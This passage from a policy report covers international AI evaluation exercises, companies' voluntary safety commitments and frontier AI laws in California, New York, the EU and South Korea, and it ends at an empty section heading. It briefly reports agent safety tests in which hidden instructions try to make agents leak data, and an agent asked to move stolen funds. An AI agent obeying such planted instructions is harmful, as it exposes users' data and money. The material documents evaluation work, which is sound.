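*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Model A passed about 46% of tasks on average and Model B about 23%. The best results in the earlier exercise, which tested ordinary conversation, were around 99%. The models and tasks were different, so this is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe.

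It would be a mistake to read 46% as "safe 46% of the time", though.

The score mixes dangerous behavior with incompetence. On the third kind of task, an agent also failed if it couldn't use its tools or refused outright. In English, agents failed roughly 30% of the harmless tasks.

Incompetence could also make a model look safer. Model B did 8 points better in Farsi than in English on the leak tasks. The Canadian team that studied the Farsi results suspected the model was just worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi. They expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

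Two more models acted as judges and disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks. In one case, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. People also disagreed with each other, for example on whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

UK AISI led the other half, on hacking. It ran the tests with Australia and the EU AI Office, using two open models, E and F, on the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier ones called Intercode. This was not a repeat of the 2024 comparison. Each institute changed different settings, to see which ones moved the score:

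- Doubling the text budget, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), produced almost no extra successes.
- Changing the prompt, or taking away one tool, had no significant effect overall. Agents that lost one tool usually found a way round with another.
- Raising the temperature, the setting for how random a model's output is, hurt one model and not the other.

The published accounts disagree on which model that was. In the detailed results it is Model E, whose average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings. In the key findings, and in the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, it is Model F, probably because somebody swapped the labels. The detailed results are more believable because they include the measurements and a plausible cause: Model F had other settings that limited its randomness.

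Some failures were the testers' fault. In one task, they told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and this error caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test computer in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The agents could still have solved those tasks another way, but their scores may be too low.

### What the institutes agree on

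The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the Network published in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Most are standard scientific practice: deciding what a test is for, publishing the method, checking the transcripts, reporting the uncertainty, and writing the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them. Members also agreed that tests should consider different languages and cultures.

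They left open whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how a capability could cause harm, and what an evaluator with little money should do first. They also left open how much evaluators should disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it.

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first detailed guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. Its most useful advice, which addresses the problem from 2024, is to always score different models in the same way but to allow different prompts when the aim is to see each model at its best. It also recommends keeping full logs, recording whether safeguards were on, and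 checking automatic graders against human grading.

The Network suggests starting with 70% to 80% of a test's questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. That works for a big test, but on Cybench it would leave 8 to 12 tasks for scoring, and a model that solved 6 out of 12 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 75%. The guidance does call these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions matters more.

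The guidance does not cover red-teaming of safeguards, agents, propensity evaluations, uplift studies or tests that need expert judgement, which are most of the tests that bear on whether a frontier model is dangerous. It also does not explain how to interpret a result. Starting with the easy part is sensible, but after almost two years the members had written common guidance only for that part.

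Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on one of the open questions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except for details such as biological test questions or new ways to bypass safeguards. France advised evaluators with few resources to ask first what decision a test could change. The Network plans to work on agents next.

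### What summits contribute

Summits have set dates and extracted promises, but none has evaluated a model. Leaders at Seoul called for the Network, its first exercise was meant to inform the discussion in Paris, and successive editions of the International AI Safety Report came out in time for a summit. Deadlines help people finish work, and an institute may find it easier to get money when its prime minister is about to host or attend a summit.

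Evaluators have gained access to unreleased models mostly through the American agreements with individual companies, which provide far more access than anything companies signed at a summit. The Paris and New Delhi texts did not expand that access, and there is no sign that they reduced it.

None of the Network's three published exercises was a pre-deployment evaluation, and most of the models tested were open ones that any institute could download.

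## Whether companies kept their voluntary commitments

Neither the White House in 2023 nor the governments at the Seoul summit in 2024 appointed anyone to check whether companies kept their promises. Academics, non-profits and campaign groups have tried to check instead, mostly by reading what the companies publish.

### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outside experts red-team its models. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised; leaks and press reports didn't count.

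Two of the researchers answered every question for every company, and they agreed on 76% of the 480 pairs of answers. The whole team then settled the disagreements. Two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, comes to only about 0.5. The researchers attributed the disagreements mostly to the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in companies' documents.

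OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined that September. Both groups had more than a year to publish something, so the gap probably reflects what sort of company signed first.

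The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, because they give Palantir full marks in one table but count it among the zeros in the text. Either figure would be the lowest for any commitment. But companies have a decent reason not to publish how they guard their weights, since the details could help someone steal them.

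The highest average score, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but this includes full marks for the half of the companies whose models produce neither.

Half of the 16 companies earned the point for outside red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with a government, through their agreements with US AISI. UK AISI had reportedly tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch, but Google did not earn the point, probably because its own documents did not show this.

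### Who published a safety framework

The main Seoul promise is easier to check, because each company had to publish a frontier safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. A month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a policy on AI that runs on devices. The other six had no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

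As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out, the six include all three Chinese signatories. They also include Mistral, the best-known AI company in France, which hosted the Paris summit. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford applauded the new frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and asked where Mistral was. METR still listed the same six in December 2025. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

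xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which consisted largely of placeholders. It then missed its own deadline for finishing the document, as 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* relates. The fuller version appeared in August 2025, six months late by the count in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged what companies published as well as when, and was harsher. Nine days after the deadline, it reported that ten of the original 16 signatories had failed to fulfil some part of the promise. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published something. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

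METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025. Most cover biological weapons and hacking, and half cover AI that automates AI research. The frameworks also differ in what each company commits to do.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Some form of oversight | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
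| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing meant to draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The strongest promise at Seoul was to halt both development and release if the risks got too high. Only six of the 20 signatories had frameworks that set conditions for halting both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic withdrew its version of the promise two months later.

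### How good the frameworks are

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework. G42 came third, with 24%.

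These marks are low, but the standard was deliberately high. It may be fairer to compare each company with the best of what they all already do. A company that copied the best-scoring passage on every criterion would get 54%. Companies could therefore make much of the improvement without new science, for instance by setting up a risk committee among senior managers, which only G42 clearly had.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. They all scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so an institute that tests a model under a voluntary agreement can't cite the developer's framework if the developer tries to tone down the institute's findings.

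The newest scorecard comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, where an A is worth 4.

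The companies did best on information sharing, where the top grade was a B+, the highest in any area. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling much more powerful AI. The institute publishes only the panel's average, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators, so outsiders cannot retrace how a grade was reached, as they can with the two academic studies.

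### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model that anyone could use for free. It published no model card, the report in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics thought Google had broken promises it made to the White House and at the Seoul summit.

On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini had already told TechCrunch that the company had not published a card because it considered the release experimental, according to a background paper by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. Google also said it had tested the model before release.

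The rest of the timeline comes mainly from PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*:

- On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a model card that did not mention outside testing.
- On 28 April it added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.
- Further reports followed up to June, but none named the testers or said whether a government was involved.

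In an open letter in late August, a group of British lawmakers accused Google of a "failure to honour" its international commitments. One of them, the former defence secretary Des Browne, warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated such commitments as optional. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models undergo checks "by UK AISI and other third-party testers". But Google said it had given UK AISI the model only after releasing it on 25 March.

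Google has a fair defence for publishing the report late, since neither set of commitments sets a deadline. Calling the release experimental is a weaker defence, because a model the public can use is also available to people who want to misuse it. Fortune reported that the lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. That definition would cover experimental releases that are open to the public.

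The complaint about outside testers is stronger. At Seoul, companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders help to assess their models. Google could have done this in one sentence but did not do so for five months. Giving the model to UK AISI after release did not clearly break the Seoul commitments, which say only that companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". But it fell short of the testing before deployment that British ministers said they had secured in 2023. In early 2024, Google DeepMind was the only major developer reported to be providing pre-deployment access.

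Other disputes have also been about which releases the commitments cover. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying that it was "not a frontier model". In early 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, its mode for hard problems, and said that the safety tests of an earlier model still applied. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Model Republic concluded that the updated Deep Think had probably been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start. If so, the public used the model for a week before Google published the relevant tests.

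### Companies rewrite their frameworks

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. Second, it had expected governments to act by the time models became this capable, and they had moved slowly. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the protections needed at higher levels. In a separate statement quoted by Firstpost,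 the company also cited "heightened competition".

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he preferred that it abandon them openly rather than break them silently later.

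Other companies explained their changes less. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of Google DeepMind's and xAI's safety frameworks and found weaker wording in both, without a clear justification. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once gave doubling the historical rate of progress as an example, but the new version gives no number. The new version also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Its draft also included capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on hacking tests when xAI released it in July 2025. The final version, a month later, omitted them.

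Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some now make whether they pause depend on what competitors do. This is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may lose the market to a less careful rival. But if several companies each measure their risk against the others, then when one lowers its standard, the others can lower theirs.

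### Why a score says little about conduct

The White House study and the SaferAI study both graded documents, so a company that protects its weights well but keeps those protections secret gets no credit for them. A company can also score highly by describing excellent procedures that it ignores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

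The choice of evidence can also change the ranking. SaferAI put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). AI Lab Watch, which looks beyond the frameworks to the companies' wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Vague promises are a different problem because they are hard to break. One White House commitment was to protect children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with child-safety organisations, but noted that encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

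A careful company that makes a precise promise can look worse than one that promises only to test "regularly", because nobody can show that the second company broke its promise. Anthropic had committed to evaluating its models every three months, and in October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round three days late. It also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, which matters more than the delay. The company then doubled the interval to six months.

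An auditor with access to internal records could check a company's conduct directly. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such reviews and names Anthropic and G42 as the companies that had committed to commission them. Anthropic limited its review to whether staff had followed the procedures, so a reviewer could pass the company without judging whether its models were safe.

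Even a perfect audit would not show whether the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 signatories of the White House commitments report what their models can do, for example, but a company selling a model would do that anyway.

### The case for and against voluntary commitments

Supporters argue that voluntary commitments create shared standards much faster than legislation can, and the dates are consistent with that. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and twelve companies had them within about eighteen months. Anthropic says its policy encouraged the others, which is plausible, though the company has an interest in saying so. The deadline set in Seoul probably helped too, since several frameworks appeared just before the Paris summit, when they were due.

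Voluntary commitments can also reach companies outside a law's jurisdiction, though getting those companies to sign has been much easier than getting them to publish a policy. G42, an Emirati company that signed at Seoul, wrote a better framework than most American companies by SaferAI's measure. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed domestic commitments very similar to the Seoul ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. But no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had published a framework by December 2025, and DeepSeek had none in mid-2026.

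There is better support for the claim that voluntary commitments help lead to law. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to have the kind of frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily, and both GovAI and Anthropic trace those rules to the voluntary versions.

Critics reply that commitments bind only willing companies and fail when competition gets tougher. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the Future of Life Institute's panel, complained that companies had backed away from promises to release systems only with adequate protections. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

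The evidence for this is strong, and some of it comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic named competition as a reason for its change, and Google DeepMind accounted for its competitors in its framework. Anthropic had put its first demanding safeguards in place in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. When it gave up its promise to pause, it had not yet reached the levels at which keeping that promise might have become very expensive. This is a bad sign for any promise that becomes more expensive to keep as models become more capable, including those in the Accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

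Critics also say that voluntary promises delay law. After the Paris summit, a commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) argued that governments should have turned the Bletchley and Seoul commitments into requirements to test models before release and share the results. Scorecards cannot settle this, because they do not show what governments would have done without the promises. In Britain, the technology secretary cited the Bletchley testing agreement when she told MPs not to expect an AI bill that session. But before the companies agreed to anything at Bletchley, Sunak had argued against rushing to regulate, so she might well have given the same answer without the agreement.

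## Binding laws from 2024 to 2026 and what they took from voluntary testing

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to make promises like these compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California and New York have since enacted milder laws, and the European Union and South Korea have brought their own laws into force. All four took a good deal from voluntary practice, especially the written frameworks. None of them routinely requires developers to let a government institute test a model before release, which is what British ministers said they had secured at Bletchley.

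### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered versions of those models that another company had spent at least $10 million developing or modifying, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Before training began, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also lists yearly audits, incident reports within 72 hours and a new regulatory board.

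The strongest clause in the California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have banned developers from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a critical harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The companies at Seoul had made a similar promise while the bill was going through the legislature, but they kept the right to set the limit themselves. SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a company had been unreasonable.

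An early version would also have given the federal testers some influence. It defined "covered guidance" to include the safety practices of comparable developers and guidance from NIST, the parent body of US AISI, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis.

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill partly because he thought that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether people used it in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that there was a problem to solve, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

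He wrote that any such law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". One of his examples was the guidance that US AISI was writing on national security risks, though the institute had not yet published any test results. Sunak had made the same argument in 2023. In both places, the argument for delaying legislation rested partly on the work of an institute set up to inform policy.

### SB 53

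After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for a policy based on evidence. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, aimed to put their recommendations into law. California State Assembly staff called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

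SB 53 does not really address Newsom's main objection. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it covers even fewer companies. The legislature conceded that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks later, and told a state department to review the definitions every year. The bigger change was that SB 53 reduced the burden on developers. It does not ban unreasonably risky releases, require audits or create a new regulator.

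California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its security for unreleased model weights. If the developer breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

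A company that broke its Seoul framework in 2024 risked only bad publicity, so this is a real change. But companies still set their own limits and can change them if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development. The law required an explanation for such a change, and Anthropic gave one.

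SB 53 is firmer about timing. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of release, and a large developer's report must include its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Google took 22 days to publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and five months to name UK AISI as a tester. SB 53 would make such delays unlawful for any model above the threshold. Calling a release "experimental" would not obviously exempt it, because the law counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it. The law makes an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and a company might try to claim that exception for a public preview.

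SB 53 also covers models that a company uses internally before release, which the Seoul commitments did not mention. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities.

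### New York, and the attempt to override the states

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble the law California had enacted. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

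The amended act copies most of SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The differences make New York somewhat stricter, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, against 15 days in California.
- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules. California gave its emergency office no such general power.
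- Large developers must register with the office and share its running costs.
- A developer needs the office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. In California it can set its own schedule.
- Fines reach $3 million for repeat violations.

The office opened registration on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

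States passed these laws despite federal efforts to block them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation out of a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that told federal agencies to challenge state laws that interfered with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the RAISE Act, signed just after the order, could face a challenge from the Justice Department. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress to override state laws on AI development.

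An executive order cannot override a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and the Senate blocked the federal AI bills of autumn 2026. By October, three states had enacted laws on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation. The report called compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule in place of its own.

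### The European Union

The EU AI Act became law in 2024 and covers far more than frontier models. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but it did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models.

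The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can designate other models. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Red-teaming, the first of the White House commitments of 2023, is therefore a legal duty in Europe.

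The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Mistral is on that list although it promised a safety framework at Seoul and had published none by mid-2026. The code may not change what the public sees, because a signatory sends its framework to the EU AI Office and has to publish a summary only where this would help to assess or reduce the risk. In California, developers publish the framework itself, but in less detail than the version the EU AI Office receives.

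The Commission can also compel companies to give it access to their models, which UK AISI and CAISI cannot do. It can first demand documents. If those are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must then provide access through its API or by other technical means, including the source code. After that, the Commission can require changes, or order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

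### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it concerns support for the industry, labels on AI-generated content and "high-impact" uses such as medical devices. Article 32 requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. A government decree set the threshold for these systems at 10²⁶ operations.

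The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. Developers do not have to submit their models to South Korea's AI Safety Institute.

| Law | Who is covered | Written framework | Outside testing | Incident reporting | May a government demand access to the model? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
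| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100m | Yes, before training | Yearly outside audit | 72 hours | No, but the attorney general could see the full safety protocol | 10% of the cost of training computing; 30% for repeats |
| SB 53 (in force) | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue over $500m | Yes, published | Must describe its use | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | No | $1m per violation |
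| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Almost the same as SB 53 | Yes, published | Must describe its use | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | No | $1m; $3m for repeats |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designated | Yes, under the code | Yes under the code, with exceptions | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes | 3% of turnover or €15m |
| Korean AI Basic Act (in force) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Risk management system | Not required | Must monitor and respond; no fixed deadline | No, but the ministry can demand documents and inspect premises | 30m won |

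### The Seoul commitments in legal form

The framework is the main link between the voluntary period and these laws. In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice but that their reporting was too uneven to protect the public. Wiener's office said in a release on the California State Senate website that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". The subjects a framework must cover closely match the Seoul list, which the European code also follows.

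| Seoul commitments (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | EU Code of Practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Publish a framework and comply with it | Write a framework and give it to the AI Office |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risks | Describe thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Define tiers of risk and decide which are acceptable |
| Explain how risks will stay within the thresholds | Describe safeguards and how the company reviews them | Put safeguards in place and report on them |
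| Do not develop or deploy a model at all if its risks stay above the thresholds | No equivalent | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable |
| Make people responsible internally | Describe internal governance | Assign responsibility for each systemic risk |
| Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part | Summarise how far outside evaluators took part | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions |
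| Explain changes to the approach publicly | Publish changes and reasons within 30 days | Give the AI Office the new version within five business days |

The fourth row matters most, because California left out the promise to stop. A developer may still include that promise in its framework, but SB 53 would then bind the developer to it for as long as it stayed there, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against including it. The European code keeps the promise, although the company is again the first to judge which risks are acceptable.

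### The duty that is missing

Outside testing has changed less than other voluntary practices. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer to describe how it uses third parties and to disclose how far they took part in assessing each model. A developer that used no third parties could probably comply by saying so, though the disclosure would be embarrassing. Neither state office has a right to test models.

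The European code goes further by requiring independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. It also suggests giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days for most tests, while the Bletchley testing statement set no minimum.

Even the Commission's power under Article 92 is for investigations, and it does not require companies to submit each new model for testing and wait for an answer. In the United States, the federal review of unreleased models under Executive Order 14409 is formally voluntary.

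There are practical reasons for the gap. A legislature that required government testing would have to decide what happens when a model does badly, and in 2024 the institutes themselves thought the science was too immature to certify a model as safe. An American state would also need somebody to run the tests, but California has no institute of its own, and CAISI answers to a federal administration that wants to override the state's law. The companies objected to the new regulator in SB 1047, which suggests they would have objected to a state testing laboratory too.

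New York may go further with a proposed "RAISE Act 2.0", which would give regulators more power to scrutinise how companies develop models and might limit their computing resources, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). But independent auditors licensed by the state would do the checking, so government staff would still not test models themselves.

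### Did the tests persuade anyone?

Little evidence suggests that legislators acted on the institutes' findings. Timing explains this for the earliest legislation. European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, before any institute had published a result, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 seven weeks before the first joint British and American report.

SB 53 is a fairer test, since several test reports were public when it passed. In their findings, California's legislators cited their own hearings, the expert group's report and the companies' frameworks, but named no government institute. Statutes seldom list technical evidence, so legislators may still have read the test reports or learned of their results indirectly, for instance through the International AI Safety Report.

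The influence is much easier to see in the laws' wording. SB 1047 adopted the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Executive Order 14110. The threshold then passed to SB 53 and from there to the RAISE Act, outlasting the order itself. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also covers the dangers that the order gave as examples and adds serious crimes that a model commits without human supervision.

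People also carried ideas from the voluntary efforts into the new rules. Yoshua Bengio, who had advised the British taskforce and chairs the International AI Safety Report, helped lead the drafting of the European code's safety chapter.

The institutes may gain more influence now that the laws exist. A framework under SB 53 or the RAISE Act must explain how the company incorporates national and international standards. If CAISI finishes its guidance on uplift studies, a developer in California will have to explain what use it makes of the guidance. CAISI, which has no legal powers, would then have some influence over what the law requires. However, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. If CAISI's testing agreements count as contracts, a confidentiality clause in one of them could override the duty to disclose.

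### The British bill

Britain's AI safety institute is the best funded, but it has no basis in law. Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and listed no AI bill.

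Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, was more definite in November 2024, when he told a Financial Times conference that a bill would come within a year. It would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The bill would thus have addressed both of the institute's weaknesses, its dependence on the companies' permission and on the prime minister's.

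Britain's AI safety bill did not appear. In February 2025, the month Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay in line with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June, copyright had become a second reason for delay. Members of the House of Lords had fought the government for months over AI companies' use of copyrighted work, and Kyle now planned a larger bill covering both copyright and safety. This tied a narrow measure with fairly wide support to one of the most bitter arguments in British technology policy and delayed it by at least another year.

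Kyle left the department in September 2025, and ministers have still not introduced a bill. The only AI bill before Parliament in 2025 came from Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer who wanted a new AI authority. Bills from individual peers rarely pass without the government's support.

The institute now sits in the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister than before, which is the opposite of the direction Kyle described. Its access still depends on the companies' consent. Ministers could reply that it has done well without a statute. Kyle said in 2024 that the voluntary agreements were working, and developers have become more willing to share models since then. Most of those developers are American, so Britain would also have to enforce a law against companies that the White House has promised to defend from foreign regulation.

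### First enforcement

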